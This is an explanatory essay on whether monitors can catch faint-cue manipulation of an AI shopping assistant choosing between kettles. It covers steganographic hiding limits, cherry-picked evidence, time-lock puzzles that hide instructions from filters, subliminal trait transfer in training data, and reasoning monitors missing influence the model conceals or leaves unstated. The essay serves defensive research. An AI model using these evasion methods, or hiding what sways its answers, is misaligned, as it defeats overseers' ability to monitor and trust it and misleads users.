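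The kettle compiler, who only wants to influence a choice between two products, has less to communicate than a prisoner. But the shopping assistant has no secret key, so if attacked files had exactly the same distribution as honest ones, it would recommend A equally often for both. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give any event. Recommending A is an event, so an attack can't change its probability by more than this distance. An attack that raises the share of files leading to A from 20% to 80% must create a distance of at least 0.6.

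An attack therefore can't change the model's average behaviour without leaving some signature. But the signature may be only the changed recommendation, and a monitor that flagged every file that leads the model to recommend A would also flag 20% of honest files. It also matters which honest files the monitor uses for comparison, because in the setup studied by Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked file matches only the honest files where A is better.

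### The square-root law

Perfect hiding is rare in practice. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) calls it unlikely for digital media, because neither the hider nor the detector knows the source perfectly. It is easier in text written by a known language model, since the model defines the distribution. When hiding is imperfect, the amount that escapes detection typically grows only with the square root of the amount of cover material. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives an example in which four times as much cover material can hold only twice as many hidden bits at the same probability of detection.

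Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a short proof for a series of *n* independent bits. Each innocent bit is 1 with probability *p*. The sender uses about *m* of them, scattered at random, and a used bit is 1 with a different probability *q*. The warden counts the ones, which amounts to a sum test with *m* cues:

$$z=\frac{m(q-p)}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

If *m* grows faster than √*n*, *z* grows without limit and the sender can be detected from the count. If *m* grows more slowly than √*n*, the KL divergence, which is about *z*²/2, shrinks to zero, and eventually no test can do much better than chance.

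Experiments on images agree with the law. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) repeated earlier tests with newer hiding and detection methods on two sets of nearly 10,000 images each. Messages stayed about equally detectable when their length grew with the square root of the image size. Adding a logarithmic factor seemed to fit modern methods better. That factor reflects how many bits the sender can encode in a given number of changes, so it matters less to a manipulator, who cares about the changes themselves.

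What the law implies for influence over a language model is an inference, because these studies measured hidden bits rather than persuasion. Suppose each cue shifts the monitor's score by *d* standard deviations and adds *w* to the model's log-odds. If all cues count in full, an attacker who keeps *z* fixed can add a total of

$$z\sqrt n\,\frac{w}{d}.$$

The ratio *w*/*d* is the influence an attacker gets for each unit of suspicion. The table uses the earlier kettle cue, which multiplies the odds by 1.1, with a *d* of 0.3. At a *z* of 1, a sum test with a 1% false-positive rate catches 9% of attacks. The last column assumes that later cues have less effect, with α set to 0.5 in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. The compiler needs to add 4.6 to reach even odds.

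| Scores in the text | Cues at a *z* of 1 | Share of scores | Log-odds added, full force | Log-odds added, fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 47 | 24% | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 333 | 3.3% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 40,000 | 667 | 1.7% | 64 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,333 | 0.3% | 318 | 5.5 |

As the text grows, the share that is altered falls, but the total influence rises, and the compiler needs only a fixed amount. So the law doesn't prevent manipulation in long texts, although fading cues can make the necessary text extremely long. Honest evidence may offer more protection. If every honest sentence adds 0.01 to the log-odds of kettle B, 200 sentences add 2 and 10,000 add 100. This evidence grows in proportion to the text's length, so it eventually overtakes an attack whose influence can grow only with the square root of that length.

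The law also assumes that the monitor can't predict where the changes are. Ker proved that the secret key specifying their locations must grow at least in proportion to the message. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 positions could contain cues and the monitor tested only those, 333 cues would give a *z* of 3.2 instead of 1. An attacker who always puts praise for A at the end of a paragraph would be easier to detect for this reason.

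A warden who doesn't know the normal level of noise is much easier to deceive. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, studied a sender whose signal reaches both the receiver and a warden through channels that randomly flip bits. When the noise levels are known, the length of the hidden message can grow only in proportion to √*n*, where *n* is the number of bits sent. If each noise level is fixed during the transmission but known only to lie within a certain range, the length can grow in proportion to *n*, under suitable conditions on the two ranges.

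Suppose the share of ones in innocent traffic is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 30%, and a sender raises it by one percentage point. Even with unlimited data, the total variation distance between innocent and altered traffic is only 0.1. Natural variation between honest texts limits detection in the same way. Che and colleagues recommend taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt", because results depend heavily on what each model assumes the sender can do.

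### Choosing among genuine texts

An attacker can also manipulate a model without altering any text, by choosing which honest text it reads. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies this kind of manipulation, in which the evidence is true.

Suppose one honest file in five leads the assistant to recommend kettle A. A compiler who discards honest files until one does so will need five on average. Any given file is then at most five times as common among the chosen files as among honest ones. If a share *q* of honest files would serve the compiler's purpose, a monitor with a false-positive rate of *F* therefore has a recall of at most

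$$R\le\frac{F}{q}.$$

At a 1% false-positive rate, no test can catch more than 5% of the chosen files, even with unlimited computing power. The total variation distance is 0.8, which by itself would allow a test to catch up to 81% of them, so a large distance doesn't guarantee that a monitor can catch many of them when false alarms must be rare. The attack loses this protection if only one honest file in 1,000 favours A, because a monitor could then flag every file that favours A and raise few false alarms.

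The compiler might instead pick reviews one at a time, each time taking whichever of two genuine reviews favours A more. A test on single reviews would then catch at most 2% of the chosen ones at a 1% false-positive rate, but the collection as a whole has a signature. If honest reviews have independent, normally distributed scores with a known average, the total score of forty chosen reviews is on average 3.6 standard deviations above that of forty honest ones, and a test on the total catches 93% of such files. If honest files' averages vary half as much as single reviews do, the test catches 10%.

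Scientific publishing has the same problem. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows that a researcher who tests a new method on many datasets and reports only the best half of the results can claim an improvement that doesn't exist. Each reported result is genuine, but a standard test fails because it assumes the reported results are a random sample.

It may also be impossible to detect selection from the collection alone. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that one plausible class of selective reporting produces exactly the same published statistics as honest reporting about different true effects. The published results therefore can't set an upper limit on how much damage selection has done. In the kettle example, a file of favourable reviews could be a biased selection about a mediocre kettle or a fair sample about a good one. A monitor could distinguish the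 two much more easily if it could see every review the compiler had to choose from.

Evidence from collections can be weak, as it is in news reporting. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) scored outlets for selective reporting. Six outlets rated as left-biased averaged 15.1, seven rated as right-biased averaged 8.9, and two centrist outlets averaged 8.4. The differences partly follow the ratings, but the groups are too small to support a threshold for accusing any one outlet. The same kind of selection can also bias training data.

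### Instructions that a filter can't read in time

These limits apply even to monitors with unlimited computing power. Cryptography adds another, because two kinds of text can differ statistically in ways that no fast program can detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* to prove that filters can't protect certain language models from harmful prompts.

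Their main result, Theorem 1, relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In a miniature version, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The solver has to carry out the ten steps in order, and gets 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024, and the creator can replace 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. The answer is 2⁴, or 16. With a much larger number in place of 77, solvers who can't factor it have no known comparable shortcut, and using processors in parallel doesn't help much.

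In the proof, an innocent generator writes ordinary prompts, using random numbers to choose among possible words. The attacker's generator takes about the same time to run but replaces the random numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted instruction, and its output looks like an ordinary prompt. The language model recovers both from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

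Two further theorems defeat stronger filters, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker.

| Result | What the attacker and model need | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | The model has time to solve the puzzle | Those significantly faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Theorem 2 | A secret key they share | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
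| Theorem 3 | A public key for the attacker, and a matching secret key for the model | All that run in polynomial time, even knowing the public key | Public-key encryption exists |

In theory, a program usually counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For a single prompt, Theorem 2 holds without assuming that any problem is hard to solve if the shared key is as long as the hidden instruction. The key then works as a one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing can break.

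The theorems show that such models exist, not that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues say that the model in Theorem 1 "may exhibit contrived behavior", but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that once seemed only theoretical, until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. They also argue that filters have to be weaker than the model, since an operator with an equally capable filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. But an operator might reasonably pay for an equally capable monitor on sensitive tasks, and Theorem 1 wouldn't apply to that monitor.

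The results also have little bearing on faint cues, because the attacker hides a complete instruction. The model must decode it, and changing a few words could destroy it. (Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, but only for kinds of editing that a suitable watermark can survive.) The cues in the kettle file instead influence an ordinary model as it reads the text normally. The proofs don't rule out a fast filter that responds to the same cues.

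*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) looked for a practical counterpart to the cryptographic argument. It put filters with limited numbers of queries around several current models and gave the models adversarial prompts. More queries reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but for every model and filter the rate levelled off above zero. This is weak support for the argument, because the filters chose among the models' answers instead of screening inputs, and a keyword rule decided which answers were harmful. Such a rule can count harmless answers as harmful, which would keep the measured rate above zero even with a perfect filter.

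### What a robust detector would imply

A detector that withstands every small attack would also provide a way to undo attacks, which raises a different objection to claims of having built one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves this for any task with correct answers and any proper measure of distance between inputs.

For the kettles, let the distance between two files be the number of sentences that differ. Suppose a detector accepts honest files and correctly names the better kettle. Suppose also that when an attacker has replaced up to 20 sentences, the detector either rejects the file or still names the better kettle. An assistant could then use the detector to name the better kettle for any file with up to 10 replaced sentences. If the detector accepts the file, the assistant repeats its answer. If the detector rejects the file,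 the assistant searches all files that differ from it in up to 10 sentences until it finds one that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because the original honest file is among them. The file it finds differs from the original in at most 10 + 10 = 20 sentences, so the detector's answer for it is correct.

The search is too slow to be practical. Even with a single alternative for each of 200 sentences, there are more than 20 quadrillion ways to change exactly 10. But the method needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust image classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. A claim to detect attacks at distance *e* should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under attacks at *e*/2. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at *e*/2 can be turned into a slow detector at *e*.

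Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks for which the best classifier reached 30%. The main reason was that most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attacks adapted to the detector. Where designers had mathematically proved their robustness figures, the results for detectors and classifiers agreed to within two percentage points, as the theorem predicts.

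The theorem carries over to text if the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two texts is never greater than the sum of their distances to any third text. The number of replaced sentences meets this condition. However, limits on faint cues often require that readers not notice the difference, and such a rule doesn't meet it. Readers might miss the change from one version to a second and from the second to a third, yet easily notice the change from the first to the third.

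The 12-of-14 result is harder to apply to shopping assistants, because it depends on a long record of attempts to build robust image classifiers, and shopping assistants have no comparable record. The check also applies only to claims about every attack within some distance. The claim that a monitor catches 90% of one known collection of tilted files implies nothing so implausible, but the monitor's designers can't assume that it will also catch files compiled by someone who has studied it.

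## Does it help to watch how the model responds?

The designers of a monitor that scores only text have to guess what an attacker wants. Watching the protected model can narrow that guess, because an attack succeeds only if it changes what the model does. For the kettle file, the designers could measure how far each sentence moves the assistant towards A, read its written reasoning, inspect its internal activity, or alter the file and see whether the recommendation changes.

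### What knowing the direction is worth

Suppose an attack shifts all *n* scores of a text by μ standard deviations, some up and some down. The pattern of ups and downs is the attack's direction. Designers who know it can reverse the scores that the attack lowers and then run a sum test, for which

$$z_{\text{known}}=\frac{n\mu}{\sqrt n}=\mu\sqrt n.$$

Designers who don't know the direction can add up squared scores. An innocent squared score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and the shift raises its mean by μ². This gives

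$$z_{\text{unknown}}=\frac{n\mu^2}{\sqrt{2n}}=\mu^2\sqrt{\frac n2}.$$

With 10,000 scores, a *z* of 3 requires a shift μ of 3/100, or 0.03, if the direction is known. If the direction is unknown, μ² must be 3/√5,000, or about 0.042, so μ must be about 0.2. Knowing the direction therefore lets a test detect shifts about seven times smaller, or about 22 times smaller with a million scores.

Partial knowledge also helps a lot. If the designers' guess has a correlation of 0.5 with the true direction, *z* halves and the required shift doubles, but only to 0.06. If they have 1,000 candidate directions, they can test each one and divide the false-positive rate among them. Catching 75% of attacks at an overall false-positive rate of 1% then takes a shift of about 0.05.

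Once a shopper asks which kettle to buy, a monitor can use the protected model to score each sentence by how much it changes the model's log-odds of recommending kettle A. This score responds to any cue that affects the recommendation, even one that leaves perplexity unchanged. A monitor that screens web pages before anyone has asked a question would have to test for many possible directions of influence.

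However, honest texts vary along this direction too. In a sensible assistant, the sentences that move the recommendation are mostly those with evidence about the kettles, and honest files contain different amounts of it. If the averages of honest texts vary along the known direction with a standard deviation of 0.05, the shift needed for a *z* of 3 rises from 0.03 to 0.15. The sum of squares still needs a shift of about 0.2, provided honest texts vary in no other direction, so most of the advantage of knowing the direction is gone.

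### Traits hidden in training data

Researchers have studied the search for an unknown direction most closely in training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard everything except plain lists and use those to fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same model. The student then often names cats as its favourite animal.

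Cloud and colleagues failed to find the trait in the lists with methods such as asking other models to judge them. One explanation is that the numbers have no meaningful link to cats. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives. This suggests that the trait passes largely through accidental quirks that the two models share.

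The cues in the kettle file are different, because "a bit slow" means roughly the same to any model. A closer parallel is *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, whose experiments start from existing examples and only choose among them. The theory assumes that a model's log-probability for a response *r* to a prompt *p*, under an instruction *s*, is approximately an inner product of two vectors:

$$\log \Pr[r\mid s,p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\varphi(s)\rangle.$$

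One vector depends only on the example and the other only on the instruction. Each example then has some small correlation, positive or negative, with any behaviour an instruction could produce. To measure it, the method compares the response's log-probability with and without the instruction:

$$\Delta_{p,r}=\log\Pr[r\mid s,p]-\log\Pr[r\mid p].$$

The experiments used preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred one's and kept the examples with the highest results. Each of these examples pushes the model only slightly towards the behaviour, but the pushes add up, as the kettle cues do. In one case, the instruction was to answer in Spanish, and a model trained on the selected examples answered in Spanish even though the data contained none. Such effects also transferred between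 model families. Lecture notes from MIT describe them as amplifying tendencies a model already has rather than giving it new information.

### Recovering the trait from a dataset

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for the instruction behind such data. Their method starts from a property of the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the data. Let *s*\* be the teacher's instruction and *s* any other. The expected loss of the original model under *s* is

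$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathbb E_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big)+\mathbb E_x\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big),$$

where *H* is entropy and *D* is relative entropy. The entropy term doesn't depend on *s*, and the relative entropy is zero when *s* equals *s*\*. So no instruction predicts the data better than the one that produced them, at least with unlimited and unfiltered data. Finding the trait becomes a search for the best-predicting instruction.

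The SALVE method first replaces the instruction with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the same model to write out its instructions in words. The model often gives a generic reply, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it tries 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts and keeps the four that best predict a batch of 256 examples.

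Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on four datasets of 10,000 number lists, each generated by a teacher model with a preference for a different animal, and ran each method five times per dataset. The table compares SALVE with three of the competing methods. LARGO, like SALVE, uses the model to put tuned vectors into words, GBDA searches directly for a string of tokens, and OPRO uses GPT-5.4-mini to propose instructions from examples.

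| Instruction | Loss | Model names the animal when given it | Recovered texts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 80% | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| None | 0.523 | 4% | – |

Five other methods that search for token strings also never named the animal. GBDA closed 63% of the gap in loss between no instruction and the teacher's instruction, not far behind SALVE's 76%, but its texts were gibberish. A search can therefore find much of the statistical signal without producing text that lets a human identify the trait. OPRO's proposals, by contrast, were readable but generic.

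The losses also show that much of the difficulty lies in finding the direction. If they are averages per token, as is usual, a list of 30 tokens raises the log-odds of the teacher's instruction over no instruction by 30 × 0.113, or 3.4, which multiplies the odds by about 30. Someone who already had the right instruction could identify its effect from a few lists, assuming the innocent alternative is the same model without the instruction.

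An informal test in *subliminal learning across models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests the same. Claude was warned that three datasets might be poisoned, but was not told about subliminal learning, and it identified the poison in one of them. Another user's experiment had already succeeded with all three datasets.

SALVE could also usually identify the animal from datasets that hardly changed the preferences of two Llama students under standard training. When Hu and colleagues added 16 arbitrary tokens to the student's instructions during training and evaluation, the preference appeared. Whether a dataset is harmful can therefore depend on the training method, so an auditor who tests only one trained model may miss the trait.

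SALVE was less consistent on preference data. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 response pairs to encourage either flattery or malice, and ran SALVE three times with each of five models. A language model read each recovered text and predicted how the data would change behaviour, and another judged the predictions. For almost every model, at least one of the three runs led to mostly correct predictions, while randomly chosen data almost never did. But some texts contained invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates. All the datasets had a hidden trait by design, so the results are little guide to how often SALVE would raise false alarms on ordinary data, which can have its own quirks.

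### Finding a trait without a readable instruction

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, looked for the trait in the student's weights. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher. It fine-tunes the same base model on each and records the change in weights, Δⱼ. The teacher's trait should affect every dataset in much the same way, while the skills that the datasets teach should differ. STIFLE therefore looks for the direction

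$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta,$$

where Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is the matrix of variances and covariances between datasets. For directions that vary independently of one another, this amounts to dividing each average by its variance.

For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 1/0.02, or 50, for the trait and 6/10.7, or 0.56, for the skill, so the result points almost entirely along the trait.

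Egan and colleagues created datasets for ten tasks, including number lists, name lists, code, mathematics and news summaries. They computed the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. They report that removing the right amount eliminated the animal preference without harming performance on any task they evaluated. When they instead changed the weights by a large multiple of the direction, the model mentioned the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. An auditor could therefore discover the trait without guessing it first. Even larger changes made the model incoherent.

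STIFLE returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so a person has to check what that direction does. Egan and colleagues proved that STIFLE finds a trait only if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any skill and varies independently of the skills. Their experiments met the first condition by design, since the teacher had the same instruction for every task. They tested only one model, which had 7 billion parameters, and did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions.

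### Why one prompt is harder than a dataset

Both methods work better with more data. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations per example gives a *z* of 3 over 10,000 examples, but only 0.42 over the 200 sentences of the kettle file. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall falls from 75% with the 10,000 examples to 3% with the kettle file.

A large dataset also lets the auditor check a suspected pattern on examples left out of the search. SALVE's 128 vectors contain more than 450,000 adjustable numbers for the model in its main experiment. If fitted to a single file of 4,000 tokens, they could match the author's habits as easily as an attack, and little text would be left to tell the two apart. STIFLE doesn't work on a single file because it relies on finding what stays the same across several.

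A dataset auditor also has more time. It can be reasonable to tune vectors or fine-tune ten models before a training run, but an input monitor has to finish its check before the shopper gets an answer.

### Reasoning that leaves out the influence

For a single input, the easiest response to watch is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested whether a monitor reading this text can tell that an irrelevant detail has changed a model's answer. They presented each detail either implicitly, as part of the context (usually a casual remark), or explicitly, with instructions to act on it and conceal having done so.

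They tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on four kinds of task. The monitor, GPT-5, was given the model's reasoning and a description of the exact detail to look for. A real monitor wouldn't have that description. The table shows how often GPT-5 detected the detail's influence when it had changed the model's behaviour.

| Task | Example of the detail | Implicit | Explicit |
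|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | An airline has faced criticism over labour practices | 16% | 62% |
| Rating poems, essays, job candidates or patients | The poet is vegan | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | Correct answers in the worked examples share one position | 19% | 60% |
| Writing code with any software library | A library's team has treated contributors badly | 93% | 94% |

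Explicit instructions were easier to detect because the models tended to mention them in their reasoning, despite being asked to keep them secret. On everyday choices, the closest match to the kettle question, Duzan and Cooper Stickland tried five monitors that differed in model and instructions. Individual monitors caught 4% to 23% of implicit influence and 51% to 83% of explicit influence. At least one monitor caught 27% of the implicit cases and 88% of the explicit ones. If their misses on implicit cases had been independent, together they would have caught about 53% of them. Most of the evidence needed to catch the rest was therefore probably absent from the reasoning, and adding more monitors of the same kind would help little.

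False alarms explain part of the gap. On the everyday choices, when the model's choice hadn't changed, the GPT-5 monitor still flagged 39% of explicit cases, compared with 3% of implicit ones. It was often detecting the instruction itself, whether or not the model had followed it.

Implicit influence was harder to detect when the system prompt told models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and convenience. Detection on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, while the details changed almost as many choices as before. An operator who adds such an instruction to make an assistant fairer could mainly be removing the evidence of bias from its reasoning.

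Detection improved when the model had to work out what the detail meant. Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced a remark about a company with a chain of ownership facts scattered through the prompt, which the model had to trace to learn which company had done wrong. On the remarks they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. But a model doesn't have to reason in writing to respond to a faint cue like "a bit slow".

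The multiple-choice task comes closest to a faint-cue attack, because no single worked example is suspicious and the pattern exists only across them. The monitor of the model's reasoning detected the pattern in only 5% of the changed answers, excluding those from Grok 3 Mini, whose reasoning often mentioned it. A simple count of answer positions would find it, because with five possible positions, the chance that eight correct answers all share one is 1 in 78,125. A test on the input does far better here than a monitor of the reasoning, provided the test's designers thought to count positions.

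The other details were whole sentences that a reader could point to, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be for cues spread over forty reviews. Newer models may also write down less of what influences them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

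### Reading the model's internal activity

Lindsey thinks this trend makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards such safety work and away from trying to fully explain how networks operate. Theory also gives a reason to look inside the model, because Ball and colleagues' theorems concern filters outside it, and an instruction that the model decodes has to appear somewhere in its computation.

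Activations can contain conclusions that a model never states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions included user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the original model could infer from context. The descriptions also showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. A similar tool might reveal that an assistant had come to favour kettle A before it answered, but an honest file could produce the same preference.

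But a description can convey the general subject of an activation and still be unreliable about the details. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave monitors several accounts of a conversation, one true and the others with one or two false claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched performance with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. A language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same monitor scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Monitors using the descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from.

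Denamganaï also tested a case closer to manipulation, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The correct label came from rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, could detect the hint's effect in both models. The English descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little information about its effect.

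The probe had the advantage of a known direction, because it learned its weights from labelled examples of one kind of influence. Designers could train a similar probe on kettle files whose cues did or didn't change the recommendation. It's an open question whether this new probe would work on other products or other kinds of cues. It would also have to distinguish cues from honest evidence that changes the recommendation just as much.

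Methods that work on related problems may not detect manipulation by faint cues. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it, and reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. An assistant swayed by faint cues isn't cheating, and its activations may represent only the conclusion that kettle A is better. Hadley and Gultepe found a related limit in training data. When they biased the teacher by adding a vector to its activations, the original model's activations on the resulting lists did not correlate with that vector, but there was a correlation with the model's gradients, which show how training on the lists would change it.

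Monitors of internal states also need thresholds, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that theirs raised too many false alarms on real users' prompts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring techniques in general that many are new and their limits are "poorly understood".

### Removing parts of the input

To test more directly whether a detail in a text influenced a model, one can remove it and run the model again. Duzan and Cooper Stickland did this to find which answers their details had changed. On the everyday choices, the comparison showed that adding a casual remark against the model's usual choice changed 31% to 53% of answers, depending on the model. The reasoning monitor missed most of these changes.

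Such a test needs the precautions they took. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so they ran each choice five times without the remark and kept only the choices on which at least four runs agreed. For ratings, they collected 20 with the detail and 20 without, and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and at least half a point. In one coding experiment, the detail took up a long block of text. Extra text can change an answer whatever its content, so they compared that block with an equally long block of neutral facts.

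These tests worked because the experimenters knew what to remove and because a single remark often had a large effect. With faint cues, the monitor doesn't know which sentences to remove, and each cue has only a small effect. For example, an assistant that would recommend A 1% of the time without any cues would recommend it 75.5% of the time with 60 of the earlier kettle cues, and 73.7% of the time with 59. If the monitor sees only the final answers, it would need about 10,000 runs of each version to measure that difference with a *z* of 3, and it would have to repeat the test for every sentence. Direct access to the assistant's probabilities would avoid the repeated runs, but many honest sentences would have an effect just as large.

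Deleting many sentences at once gives a much clearer result. Removing a random half of the cues lowers the probability of recommending A to about 15%, and running each version eight times would typically be enough to detect the difference. In practice, the drop could be smaller if the text is redundant, like the political texts Geng and colleagues tested.

A large fall still wouldn't show manipulation, because deleting cues from an honest file with 60 small pieces of real evidence for A would cause the same fall. To separate the two cases, a monitor could rewrite every review in the same plain style and shuffle the order, which changes the presentation but keeps the content. The recommendation should then fall back towards 1% if the 60 cues consist only of wording and order, and stay near 75% if they are real evidence.

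The experiments by Boix-Adsera and Tessler make this plausible, since the choice of paraphrases alone could move a model's answer from one extreme to the other. But no published study appears to measure the recall or false-positive rate of such a test on faint cues. When two kettles are nearly equal, rewriting an honest file could also change the recommendation, so the designers would need to know how often that happens. The rewriting model might also preserve the slant or add its own. Rewriting can't undo a biased selection either, because the favourable reviews the compiler chose would still be favourable in plain words.
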